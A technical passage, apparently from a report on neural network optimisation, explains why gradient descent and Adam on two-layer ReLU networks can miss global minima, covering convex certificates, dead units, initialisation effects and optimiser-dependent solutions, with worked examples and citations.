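where pᵢ is the network's current probability of label 1. Scaling the new unit's input weights and output weight down to a tiny size ε reduces the loss by about ε²|g|, if its output weight has the sign of g, and adds ε²λ to the penalty. It therefore helps only if |g| > λ. In the solution, yᵢ − pᵢ is 0.03, −0.09 and 0.03. The value of |g| is exactly 0.01 in the directions of the three existing units and smaller in every other direction, so no new unit helps. Because the problem is convex, this proves that no network of any width has a lower penalised loss. It also shows that a two-unit network can't reach 0.191, since the solution needs all three directions.

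Units 1 and 2 both receive an input of exactly zero from the point at 0, so the global minimum is at a kink. If we vary the bias of unit 1 alone, the slope of the penalised loss jumps from −0.024 just below zero to 0.048 just above. A run that stops only when the gradient falls below 10⁻⁵ would therefore never stop at this network.

Suppose a run with three units starts with two of them dead and the third active only on x = 1. Weight decay shrinks the dead units towards zero without reviving them. The remaining unit ends up computing 3.48 max(0, x), which gives the other two points a probability of ½. The penalised loss is 0.507, and the run makes no further progress. But for a unit with input weight −1 and bias 0, |g| is 1/6, almost 17 times λ, so adding a tiny unit active on x = −1 would lower the loss.

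The same quantities give a lower bound without solving the convex problem. Pilanci and Ergen note that its dual, a companion maximisation problem, can limit how far any run is from the optimum. For cross-entropy, start from the probability qᵢ that the network assigns to the wrong label of each point. If |g| exceeds λ in some direction, multiply all the qᵢ by λ/max|g|. The lowest possible penalised loss is then at least

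(1/n) Σᵢ [ −qᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − qᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) ].

For the optimal network, no shrinking is needed, and the bound equals the network's loss, 0.191. For the stuck run, the bound is 0.094, which proves that the run's loss is at most 0.413 above the minimum; the true gap is 0.316. Calculating the bound requires finding the largest |g| over all directions, which is easy with six patterns but hard with very many.

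Ergen and Pilanci prove that every stationary point of the penalised loss, including those at kinks, solves a smaller version of the convex problem that contains only the patterns of the network's units at that point. A stuck run has therefore reached the lowest penalised loss possible with its patterns. In the example, none of its units is active on −1 but not on 1.

A practical test is therefore to solve the convex problem using the run's own patterns plus some random ones. If the value falls, and the new solution needs no more units than the network has, the run was not optimal. If the value doesn't fall, the run may still not be optimal, because the sample may have missed a pattern that would lower it.

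### What the benchmark revealed about training

Pilanci and Ergen used the exact problem to judge stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent with mini-batches. They trained networks on five points on a line with squared loss and weight decay, from ten random starts at each of three widths. With 8 units, SGD got stuck above the optimum. More runs succeeded with 15 units, and more still with 50. Since n + 1 is 6, even the 8-unit networks could represent the best solution, so the training caused the failures.

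They also tried a classification problem with points in the plane and hinge loss. Most SGD runs ended slightly above the optimum. When they placed a point of one class close to points of the other, all ten runs ended well above the optimum. Without the benchmark, they would have had no sign that a much lower loss existed, and could have concluded from the ten runs only that successful starts make up less than about 26% of all starts (the 3/N rule is too rough for so few runs).

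In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) tested SGD on a problem that a ReLU network can certainly solve. They labelled Gaussian data with a teacher network of 100 units and random weights, then ran SGD from ten starts to try to recover the teacher. Four runs converged to suboptimal stationary points, while every run of the convex solver classified all the training points correctly.

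Their reduced convex problem contained only 100 random patterns and those that had appeared during the SGD runs. This doesn't weaken the conclusion about the four failures, because the teacher fits the data perfectly. In general, a reduced problem can show that a run is suboptimal by yielding a better solution, but it can't certify that a run is optimal.

Mishkin and colleagues also compared methods on 438 problems, built from 73 real datasets with six penalty strengths each. They counted a problem as solved if a method got within twice the lowest penalised loss that any method found. For SGD and Adam, they took each method's best result from seven step sizes and three random seeds. The convex solver still solved 25% more problems than the better of the two. The comparison also measures speed, so SGD and Adam may have failed on some problems because they trained slowly, not because they reached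 bad minima.

### The cost of certainty

The full problem is practical only when the data have few inputs. For 1,000 points with two inputs and a bias, there are up to 999,002 patterns, each with two vectors to find. For 300 points with ten inputs and no bias, there are about 10¹⁷ patterns. Pilanci and Ergen show that the running time is polynomial in n for a fixed rank, but it grows exponentially with the rank.

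An algorithm that avoids this exponential growth in every case is unlikely to exist. Ergen and Pilanci cite a proof that this is impossible unless P = NP, even with two hidden units. In their survey of earlier work in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Kim and Pilanci (2024) report that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit. These results concern the worst datasets, but particular datasets can be much easier.

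One way to save time is to list only the patterns of a simplified dataset. Ergen and Pilanci replace X with its best approximation of a lower rank k, and then solve the convex problem for the original data with this shorter list. The penalised loss of the result is at most

(1 + Lσ/λ)²

times the optimum, where σ is the largest singular value of X that the approximation drops and L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. The result covers cross-entropy, for which L is at most 1/√n when the loss is an average over the data. If λ is 0.01 and the data have a root-mean-square size of 0.001 along the largest dropped direction, the result is within 21% of the optimum.

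Kim and Pilanci instead analyse random sampling of patterns. They assume squared loss with weight decay, Gaussian data, a fixed ratio of data points to inputs and a large enough number of inputs. With high probability, the lowest value of the sampled problem is then within a factor of C√(log 2n) of the true optimum, where C is a constant, and a solver can find it in polynomial time. For 1,000 points and 500 inputs, their formula gives about 9,000 patterns at a 5% failure setting, compared with 2⁹⁹⁹ in the full problem.

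The guarantee is too loose to benchmark individual runs, because one factor in the proof already exceeds 1,500 with those numbers. Sampling did much better than the guarantee suggests in the experiment with 300 points and ten inputs, where about 30 patterns were enough to get a good value.

They prove a similar guarantee for ordinary training. Any stationary point that a gradient method reaches from a random start is within some factor of the optimum, and this factor has the same form as the earlier one. The proof requires that fewer than half of the units' initial activation patterns change during training, and that those that do are effectively a random selection. It also requires a wide network and the same assumptions about the loss and data, so it doesn't extend to a small network trained with cross-entropy on a fixed dataset.

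## How do the starting weights decide where training ends?

The starting weights determine which units are active on which data points and which output weights are positive. Gradient descent can't reverse all of these conditions, and some of them prevent it from reaching the lowest loss.

### Units that start dead

Take XOR with inputs 0 and 1. Assume that all biases start at zero and that the input weights are independent draws from a distribution symmetric around zero. A unit with input weights (r, s) receives the inputs 0, r, s and r + s at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If r and s are both negative, which happens with probability ¼, none of these is positive and the unit is dead. (At (0,0) its input is exactly zero, where software normally sets the slope of ReLU to zero.)

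A network needs at least two live units to fit XOR. With h units, the probability of starting with at least two is

1 − (1/4)^h − h(3/4)(1/4)^(h−1),

which is 56% for two units, 84% for three and 95% for four. These figures are upper limits on the success rate, because dead units never recover. Świrszcz and colleagues observed success rates of 23–28%, 47–52% and 68–70%. Dead starts can therefore explain at most about 60% of the failures with two units, a third with three and a sixth with four.

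Świrszcz and colleagues don't report how they drew the biases, but this matters little here. If the biases come from the same Gaussian distribution as the input weights, a unit has a 28% chance of starting dead instead of 25%.

Using inputs of ±1 makes a bigger difference. With zero biases, opposite points such as (1,1) and (−1,−1) give each unit opposite inputs, so no unit starts dead. With Gaussian biases, 11% of units start dead, and both units of a two-unit network start alive in about 80% of runs. Theiss and colleagues used inputs of ±1, and only 29.6% of their two-unit runs succeeded. With either kind of bias, most of their failures began with two live units.

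### Output weights that cannot change sign

Gradient flow without weight decay conserves one quantity for each unit. To find it, multiply each slope of the loss by its own weight. The slopes given at the start of the report satisfy

vⱼ ∂L/∂vⱼ = wⱼ·∂L/∂wⱼ + bⱼ ∂L/∂bⱼ,

because both sides equal (1/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ). Under gradient flow, vⱼ² changes at −2 times the left side, and ‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ² changes at −2 times the right side. Their difference,

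Δⱼ = vⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² − bⱼ²,

therefore keeps its starting value throughout training.

If Δⱼ is positive, vⱼ² can never fall below Δⱼ, so the output weight can't reach zero or change sign. If Δⱼ is negative, the output weight can pass through zero while the input weights stay away from zero. In the balanced case, Δⱼ = 0, the output weight could reach zero only together with the input weights and bias. They shrink at most exponentially, so this can't happen in finite time, and the output weight's sign is again fixed.

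Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, describe the consequence geometrically. For a unit with two inputs and no bias, the weights with a given Δⱼ form a hyperboloid in three dimensions. It is one connected surface if Δⱼ is negative and two separate sheets, one for each sign of the output weight, if Δⱼ is positive. A network with k units of positive Δⱼ is therefore confined to one of 2ᵏ separate pieces. Many of these pieces differ only in the order of the units, so they can be grouped by how many of the k output weights are positive. That leaves k + 1 distinct cases, or 11 instead of 1,024 for k = 10. Training cannot reach the global minimum if the network's piece contains no version of that minimum, even with the units reordered or the weights rescaled.

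To demonstrate this, Nurisso and colleagues trained two units without biases to output −(x₁ + x₂) on 8,000 points in the unit square, using squared loss. When both output weights started positive with Δⱼ = 0.1, neither could change sign, and the fit was poor. With positive output weights, the network can't output a negative number, so its mean squared error can't fall below about 1.17, the error from outputting zero everywhere. When one unit had Δⱼ = −0.1 instead, its output weight changed sign and the network learned the target.

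A similar limit holds for cross-entropy. The function f is convex in the input if all output weights are positive, and concave if all are negative. Take the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and a network whose output weights all start negative with Δⱼ ≥ 0. Since f stays concave, its value at 0 is at least the average of its values at −1 and 1. The lowest loss the network can reach is 0.637, however many units it has, and it does so by giving label 1 a probability of ⅔ at all three points. Two units with positive output weights could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

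XOR has no such obstruction, because two units can fit it whatever the signs of their output weights. Both weights are positive in network C, one is positive and one is negative in network A, and both are negative in the solution that gives each point with label 0 its own unit.

He initialisation, a common scheme, draws each weight from a Gaussian whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. With two inputs and zero biases, Δⱼ is then positive with probability 1 − 1/√(1 + 2/h), which is 29% for two hidden units and 9% for ten. Nurisso and colleagues find that the probability is negligible when there are many inputs and hidden units, so this obstruction mainly affects small networks.

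They also trained classifiers with two to nine hidden units on a breast cancer dataset, using cross-entropy and 100 starts for each setting. The average test loss fell as more units had output weights that could change sign, and it depended on the number of these units rather than their share of the network. This fits the theory, but test loss doesn't measure how many runs missed the lowest training loss.

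Δⱼ can drift when training uses finite steps, although it changed by less than 1% in the experiment on the unit square. Adam doesn't conserve it at all. Nurisso and colleagues note that weight penalties also break the conservation law, but the conclusion about signs still holds for ordinary weight decay. With the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², Δⱼ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) and never changes sign, so an output weight with positive Δⱼ can approach zero but not cross it.

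The starting signs of the output weights can matter even when the conservation law allows them to change. *When Both Layers Learn* reports experiments in which two ReLU units had to represent a linear function under squared loss. Runs got stuck only if both output weights started with the same sign. All output weights share a sign in half of random starts with two units, but in only an eighth with four.

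### Small starting weights

If all the weights start very small, f is close to zero on every data point. The predicted probability p(xᵢ) is then about ½ for each point, and the error yᵢ − p(xᵢ) is about ½ or −½. So the gradient on a unit depends on which points the unit is active on, but hardly at all on the other units.

Let gⱼ be the sum (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ½)(xᵢ, 1) over the points where unit j is active, where the 1 accounts for the bias. The unit's input weights and bias change at the rate vⱼgⱼ. How fast they turn depends on the ratio of vⱼ to their length, so shrinking both by the same factor does not slow the turning. Growth takes longer, because a unit that starts at size ε needs a time proportional to log(1/ε) to reach a noticeable size. If ε is small enough, the units settle into their directions before the loss has fallen much.

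*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) describes this sequence and finds that the units align with only a few directions. It imitates the limit of infinitely small starting weights by training only some of the units at a time and adding more until the error is very small.

*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that this alignment happens for starting weights of a definite small size, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. The proof assumes gradient flow, data in general position and Δⱼ ≥ 0 for every unit, so no output weight changes sign. The directions that units can align with are the stationary points of a function on the unit sphere that measures how well a unit's output matches the errors. Units with positive output weights move towards its maxima and units with negative output weights towards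 its minima, unless they die on the way. The proof excludes data for which this function has saddles, and leaves out a small fraction of units that may start turning too slowly.

Each activation pattern contains at most one such direction, and most contain none. On XOR with inputs 0 and 1 and cross-entropy, a direct calculation gives four:

| Sign of output weight | Input weights and bias, up to scale | Active on |
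|---|---|---|
| positive | (1, −1), 0 | (1,0) |
| positive | (−1, 1), 0 | (0,1) |
| negative | (1, 1), −1 | (1,1) |
| negative | (−1, −1), 1 | (0,0) |

Each unit that settles into one of these directions specializes in one data point. (Units active on all four points receive no gradient at this stage because the errors cancel.) Two such units with positive output weights are equally likely to specialize in the same point or in different points. If the points differ, the network can fit XOR. If both units specialize in (1,0), the network behaves like a single unit and its loss tends to 0.477, even though neither unit is dead.

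More units make it more likely that some unit settles into each useful direction, but on some datasets there is only one direction to settle into. Boursier and Flammarion construct such a case with three data points and squared loss. One dataset that meets their conditions has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. The network has hidden biases but no output bias, and two ReLU units can fit the data exactly. Training from small weights goes as follows:

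1. All live units with positive output weights turn towards the same direction, in which they are active on all three points.
2. They grow together and behave like one unit. Since this unit is active everywhere, it can only compute a straight line, and it approaches the least-squares fit, which here is the constant 0.7.
3. The errors that remain are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. These are uncorrelated with every linear function, so the active units stop changing.

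Units with negative output weights don't reduce the error. To do so, their activation would have to be larger at 0 than the average of their activations at −0.9 and 0.9, which is impossible because ReLU activations are convex. A unit with a positive output weight that was active only on 0.9 would reduce the error, but all the live ones have already moved away from that position.

Training fails to reach a global minimum when the starting weights are smaller than a threshold that depends only on the data, so the result holds for any number of units. Boursier and Flammarion note that this doesn't contradict earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum, since those proofs assume a smooth activation or infinite data. Their proof of failure covers only squared loss. In later work on linear targets with Gaussian inputs, they found that only two directions remain when there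 are enough data points.

Small starting weights sometimes work better than large ones. *When Both Layers Learn* compares two starts for a linear target, with the output weights fixed at 1 and −1. The start near zero reached the optimum. The other start placed the input weights near 1.5 times the target vector, and both units' input weights ended up pointing the same way, so the network fitted the target on only half of the input space.

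### Large starting weights and the starting cell

In a wide network with large starting weights, each unit needs to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. Suppose a unit's input and output weights have size α. Changing one of them by δ changes the unit's output by about αδ, so a larger α allows a smaller δ to produce the same change. Many units can also each contribute part of the total change. Most switching lines then barely move and few activation patterns change. Researchers call this lazy training. Boursier and Flammarion cite proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum exponentially fast in this regime.

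This argument is weaker for a small network. Its starting outputs are of order α², with few units to cancel one another, so training may first have to make large changes to undo them. Cross-entropy loss is a further complication when the network can fit the data, because the weights must then eventually grow without bound.

As long as the activation patterns stay fixed, a run's loss can't fall below the lowest loss in its starting cell. For example, a single unit with no bias and an output weight fixed at 1 might be trained on the points (1,0) and (0,1), both with label 1. If its input weights start at (0.1, −0.1), it is active only on (1,0). The gradient changes only the first weight, so the second stays at −0.1 and the output on (0,1) stays at zero. The cross-entropy loss tends to (log 2)/2, or 0.347, whereas it would tend to zero from any start with two positive input weights.

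Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study the same kind of failure under squared loss. Their inputs are random vectors with so many dimensions that they are almost perpendicular. If a single unit with a positive output weight starts slightly active on every point, gradient descent reaches a global minimum with high probability. In simulations with random starts, however, if the unit was initially inactive on a point with a positive target, it stayed inactive there. They also give an explicit example in which such a start leads to a local minimum that isn't global.

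Extra units make this failure less likely. Suppose the data points are linearly independent. Then a unit can produce any non-negative output on one of its active points while its inputs on all the other points go to zero, which keeps it in the same cell or on its edge. To fit a point with label 1, the network therefore needs only one unit that is active on that point and has a positive output weight. A random unit satisfies both conditions with probability ¼, so all h units fail to do so with probability (3/4)^h. The same holds for points with label 0 and negative output weights. The probability that the starting cell allows the network to fit all n points is therefore at least

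1 − n(3/4)^h.

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, prove this bound for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. They call each cell a basin, meaning a region of weight space rather than a basin of attraction, and their cells also fix the signs of the output weights. With 10 data points, 19 units are enough for a 95% chance of starting in the best possible cell, and 35 are enough with 1,000.

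This result requires the data points to be linearly independent, so 1,000 points need at least 1,000 inputs, or 999 and a bias. The four XOR points don't meet this condition, because they span only three dimensions even with the bias. For data with few dimensions, Safran and Shamir give a different bound, where the required width grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also show that for data in a few tight clusters, a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs is again enough.

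Their results also show that the odds of a good start can change sharply with width. On one family of datasets, a single ReLU unit's chance of starting in a good cell shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. On the same data, a network is very likely to start in a good cell if its number of units is proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. Adding a unit never worsens the best loss in a starting cell, because the unit's weights can shrink to zero without leaving the cell.

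Safran and Shamir don't claim that gradient descent finds the best point in its starting cell, and it may leave that cell. They also show that, with a probability of nearly ½, a wide network starts at a higher loss than if all its outputs were zero. Under mild conditions, a path of steadily falling loss then leads from the start to the lowest loss, but gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow it.

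### When a wider network fails more often

Safran and Shamir's bound requires random biases. Many programs start them at zero instead, which puts every unit's switching point at x = 0 when the data is one-dimensional. The network is then initially linear on each side of zero, however many units it has.

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, prove that it often stays that way. They use squared loss, small steps and a family of starting distributions that includes He initialisation. No data point may lie at zero, and the best straight-line fit on each side must pass through the origin. One of their datasets has six points:

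| Input x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

On each side, the best straight line is the constant zero, which gives a loss (half the mean squared error) of 1. Six units could fit all the points exactly, but some of them would have to move their switching points past the data points at −1 or 1. The probability that any unit ever does this falls almost as fast as 1/√h as the width h grows, so wider networks are more likely to fail to fit the points exactly.

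The output weights learn faster than the hidden biases. The network's slope on one side of zero depends on about half of the output weights, so they can correct it at a speed proportional to h, the number of hidden units. Each hidden bias receives a gradient proportional to its unit's output weight, which is typically of order 1/√h. The slopes on both sides therefore reach their best values before the points where the units switch on or off have moved far. The errors on each side are then uncorrelated with any straight line, so the gradient on the biases is zero.

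Holzmüller and Steinwart checked this with 10,000 runs per setting, on samples from the six points. The probability that a switching point crossed a data point fell roughly as 1/√h, even for small networks. Mini-batch training gave similar results if they stopped each run once the loss on separate data no longer improved. When they shifted all the targets upwards, so that the best lines no longer passed through the origin, the probability stopped falling at this rate in wide networks.

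A weaker form of the effect appeared in two dimensions, in networks of 128 to 8,192 units trained on 33 points arranged along 11 rays from the origin. Random biases should help because they scatter the switching points among the data from the start. A wide enough network could then fit the data without moving the switching points.

The theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy, but the same trap exists there. Suppose the points 1 and 3 have label 1, the points 1.9 and 2.1 have label 0, and their mirror images around zero have the opposite labels. On each side, the best linear fit under cross-entropy is zero, so a network that stays linear on each side can't get its loss below log 2, about 0.693. A network with enough units could take the loss towards zero. No one has proved whether gradient descent moves the switching points far enough to escape the trap, but cross-entropy is close to a squared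 loss near f = 0, so training probably behaves similarly under both.

Dead units can also make a wider network more likely to miss the exact minimum. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) prove in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that SGD, Adam and several related methods miss the global minimum with a probability that approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer widens or the number of layers grows. They assume squared loss, distinct inputs from a bounded region and, in the simplest version of the theorem, Gaussian starting weights and biases.

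The proof relies on the number of dead units. For data anywhere in the unit square, the probability that a unit starts dead is at least the 28% calculated above for XOR, because a unit that is off at all four corners is off everywhere inside. A network with 20 units therefore starts with three or more dead units at least 94% of the time. If any error remains, three of these units could reduce it by forming a tent-shaped function like the one Świrszcz and colleagues used, but neither SGD nor Adam can revive them.

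This result assumes that the lowest possible loss is above zero. A two-layer ReLU network with as many units as data points can fit any targets if the inputs are distinct, so on a fixed dataset with distinct inputs, the assumption fails once h is large enough. For two-layer networks, the theorem therefore describes widening networks whose dataset grows too fast for them to fit. It also doesn't establish how far above the minimum a run ends. Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed in practice by reaching a loss close to the minimum.

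## Does the choice of optimiser change which minimum is reached?

Gradient descent can drive the loss to zero while Adam gets stuck, even when both start from the same weights and train on the same data. The reverse can happen on other data. Even when both optimisers reach the same low loss, the networks they train can learn different functions. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers have studied how fast optimisers converge much more than what kind of solution they reach.

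### The update rules

Full-batch gradient descent subtracts η∇L(θ) from the weights at every step. SGD does the same with g, the gradient of the loss averaged over one mini-batch:

θ ← θ − ηg.

If every data point is equally likely to be in the batch, g equals ∇L(θ) on average.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

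s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√ŝ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝ = s/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for both averages starting at zero, and t is the step number. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. On the first step, m̂ = g and ŝ = g², so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly η, regardless of the gradient's size. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, every step works this way, and the method is called sign descent.

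### One start, two ends

Suppose a single ReLU unit has two input weights, no bias and an output weight fixed at 1, and is trained with cross-entropy on one point, (2, 1), with label 1. Both input weights start at 0.1. The gradient is always proportional to (2, 1), so gradient descent changes the first weight twice as fast as the second. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which cancels the factor of two, so the weights stay equal (taking ε as zero). When the loss has fallen to 0.018, the weights are (1.58, 0.84) under gradient descent and (1.33, 1.33) under Adam.

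These weights give different functions. At the input (1, −1.5), the first unit is active and its output keeps growing, while the second unit is inactive and outputs zero. If we add this input to the training data, the difference decides whether the run succeeds:

| Training points, all with label 1 | Starting weights | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | loss tends to 0 | loss tends to 0 |
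| (2, 1) and (1, −1.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | loss tends to 0 | loss tends to 0.347 |
| (2, 1) and (−1, 1.5) | (0.2, 0.1) | loss tends to 0.347 | loss tends to 0 |

In the last two rows, the unit starts inactive on the second point. Fitting the first point happens to switch it on at the second point under one optimiser and pushes it further away under the other. (I assume small steps throughout.)

In the first row, both optimisers maximise a margin. Gradient descent finds the direction with the largest margin for weights of a given length, and Adam finds the one with the largest margin when the largest single weight has a given size. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove the result for full-batch Adam with a constant learning rate in two-layer networks without biases, if the gradient settles into a direction in which every weight's component is nonzero. A dead unit violates that condition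 unless we remove it from the network. They also prove that in some linear networks with three or more layers, a constant learning rate makes Adam's final direction depend on the starting weights, even on fixed data.

The optimiser also affects how fast the loss falls. Gronich and Vardi find that with a constant learning rate, the loss falls exponentially under Adam, at a rate that depends on β₂, whereas under gradient descent it falls roughly as 1/(t log t). For β₂ = 0.999, Adam's loss drops tenfold about every 4,600 steps. These results assume that ε is zero. In practice, once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam's steps become proportional to them again, as in gradient descent.

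Batch size can also change the direction. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs logistic regression datasets on which Adam with one example per step ends at the solution usually associated with gradient descent.

### Why no optimiser revives a dead unit

A dead unit's gradient is zero on every mini-batch as well as on the full dataset, so neither SGD nor gradient descent can move it. If the unit was dead from the start, both of Adam's running averages stay at zero, so its step is zero too. L-BFGS, a relative of BFGS, also can't move such a unit, because it builds each step from the current gradient and a few recent steps and gradients, which are all zero for that unit.

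Weight decay can still change a dead unit's weights. It normally multiplies the input weights and the bias by the same factor, so the unit's input keeps its sign at every data point and the unit stays dead. But many programs exempt biases from the penalty. The input weights then shrink while the bias stays the same, so a dead unit with a positive bias eventually switches on.

Adam can revive a unit in another way if the penalty is part of the loss, because it moves each weight towards zero by about the same amount, not by the same proportion. A unit with input weights (0.5, −0.3) and bias −0.3 has a total input of −0.1 at the point (1, 1), so it is off. After all three numbers have moved 0.2 towards zero, its total input is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and it is on. AdamW, a variant that applies the decay separately, shrinks all three in proportion, so it does not revive the unit this way. Neither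 route works on XOR, where a unit that is off at all four points stays off.

Momentum has a weaker effect. When a unit dies during training, its gradient becomes zero, but Adam's running average of past gradients, m, does not, so the unit's weights keep moving. With the usual settings, each further step is about 10% smaller than the last, and together these steps add up to about nine times the step on which the unit died. For η = 0.001, that is typically less than 0.01 per weight. Most of this movement is in the direction that switched the unit off, though it could make the unit active on a different data point.

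In deeper networks, training the earlier layers changes the inputs that a dead unit receives. This can't happen in a two-layer network, where the hidden units' inputs are the data themselves.

### Mini-batch noise

At a minimum of the full loss, the gradients from the individual training points cancel, but those in a mini-batch usually don't, so SGD keeps moving. For a single weight with gradient noise of variance σ² and a small step size η, the loss averages about ησ²/4 above the minimum. SGD soon leaves a basin whose rim is lower than this, but the time it needs to cross a higher rim grows exponentially with the rim's height. Smaller batches, which increase σ², and larger steps both make it easier to leave a shallow basin.

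The mini-batch noise in SGD only affects weights that have a nonzero gradient on some data point. In the XOR trap with loss 0.347, all the error is at two points where neither unit is active. A mini-batch with one of those points changes only the output bias, so SGD with small steps stays stuck.

The linear trap on flattened XOR is easier to escape. Both units are active on all four points, and the gradient from (0.2, 0.6), where the error is 0.61, changes both. The minima also form a flat region, so the noise can move the units along it without raising the loss. If a unit's switching line reaches the data this way, the network is no longer linear on the four points, and training may find a better fit.

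The noise in SGD's updates shrinks as the network fits every training point, because each point's gradient is proportional to its error. Under cross-entropy, this noise therefore persists at solutions that misclassify some points, but gradually fades once the network classifies every point correctly.

### Step size and curvature

Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is greater than 2/η, the displacement grows with every step and the run can't settle there.

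This limit can rule out one set of weights and allow another that computes the same function. For the earlier one-unit network with squared loss (vw − 1)², the largest eigenvalue along the zero-loss curve vw = 1 is 2(v² + w²), which is 4 at v = w = 1 and about 32 at v = 4, w = ¼. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not the second. A step size above 0.5 rules out every solution on the curve.

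Under cross-entropy, no fixed step size rules out the zero-loss solutions at infinity, because the curvature vanishes there. Qiao and Wang demonstrate this with 20 ReLU units, ten evenly spaced points and coin-flip labels. After 100,000 steps with η = 1, the loss was close to zero and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was falling towards zero instead of staying near 2/η = 2.

With more data, the run may never reach this flat region. Qiao and Wang also trained a network of 400 units on 80 to 400 points with noisy labels. From random starts, gradient descent settled on functions with finite outputs, and larger steps gave simpler functions with a higher training loss. The network fitted more of the noise with smaller steps, and the largest eigenvalue ended near 2/η.

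They then started training from networks that already fitted all 80 points. The largest step size that didn't diverge was 0.005 with margins of about 5, and 0.5 with margins of about 10. Their bound on the curvature falls by a factor of about 74 between these margins, which roughly matches the hundredfold difference in step size. The zero-loss region is therefore flat where the margins are large but sharply curved where they are smaller, and large steps can keep a run from crossing the sharply curved part.

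A run that stops improving for this reason isn't at a minimum. One can check by reducing the step size, which at a true minimum shrinks the fluctuations but doesn't change the curvature. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues tried this in *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) on a network trained with SGD for a regression task. When they cut the step size tenfold, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling.

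### Straight and bent boundaries

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of gradient descent and Adam on two-layer ReLU networks. The networks have no biases, and training changes only the input weights. The output weights are fixed, with random signs.

The data form three Gaussian clusters. In one version, the label-0 cluster is centred on (−0.375, 0) and the two label-1 clusters on (0.225, ±0.3), all with standard deviation 0.1. The best possible boundary bends around the label-0 cluster, close to x₁ = −|x₂|/2.

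Vasudeva and colleagues prove their result for infinite data and a linear loss, which decreases without limit as the output rises for label 1 or falls for label 0. They assume the clusters are far enough apart relative to their spread.

- Under gradient flow, every unit with a positive output weight turns towards (1, 0) and every unit with a negative one towards (−1, 0). The boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0.
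- Under sign descent from small weights, the units with positive output weights turn towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on whether they start above or below the horizontal axis. The others turn towards (−1, 0). In a wide network, the boundary is x₁ = −|x₂|/3.

As a positive unit turns towards (1, 0) under gradient flow, it becomes almost equally active on both label-1 clusters, and their vertical pulls nearly cancel. Sign descent turns even a small imbalance into a full-sized step, which keeps the unit on the diagonal. For negative units, the vertical step reverses direction at every iteration, so it has no lasting effect.

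They also prove that, under certain conditions on the clusters, the bent boundary misclassifies fewer new points. Because the theorems use a linear loss, they are mainly a guide to early training, when the outputs are close to zero and the gradient of cross-entropy is nearly proportional to that of the linear loss.

The contrast is weaker if each cluster shrinks to a single point. For the positions above, their formulas then predict that 30% of the positive units end up in a direction other than horizontal under gradient descent, compared with 59% under both sign descent and Adam with β₁ and β₂ close to 1. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always produce a straight boundary, even in this family of problems.

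The experiments used cross-entropy and finite data. With 1,000 units and 5,000 points from slightly different clusters, gradient descent again gave a nearly straight boundary and Adam a bent one. At a similar training loss, Adam's accuracy on new data was 0.32 percentage points higher. The gap was 0.595 points when the clusters were closer together and 0.203 points with 20 inputs and 500 units. With mini-batches of 50, Adam's boundary was straighter than in full-batch training but not as straight as SGD's.

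The differences in accuracy are small, and Adam ran with β₁ = β₂ = 0.9999, far from the usual settings. Matching the training loss also doesn't show that either run had reached a minimum. With more training, gradient descent might move away from the straight boundary.

A test on images gave a larger difference. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a coloured patch in the corner that also indicated the class. They stopped both SGD and Adam at a cross-entropy of 0.005, so the training losses were nearly equal, but the two networks computed quite different functions. On test images with the patch colours swapped, the SGD network classified 66.6% correctly and the Adam network 86%. A linear model agreed with the SGD network on 95.5% of its predictions and with the Adam network on 84%.

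### Drift along a set of minima

Noise can also move a run between solutions with the same loss. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, calculate where this drift leads when training adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. SGD drifts towards solutions where the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries is small, while Adam drifts towards those where the sum of the square roots of these entries is small, which favours a few large entries over many moderate ones.

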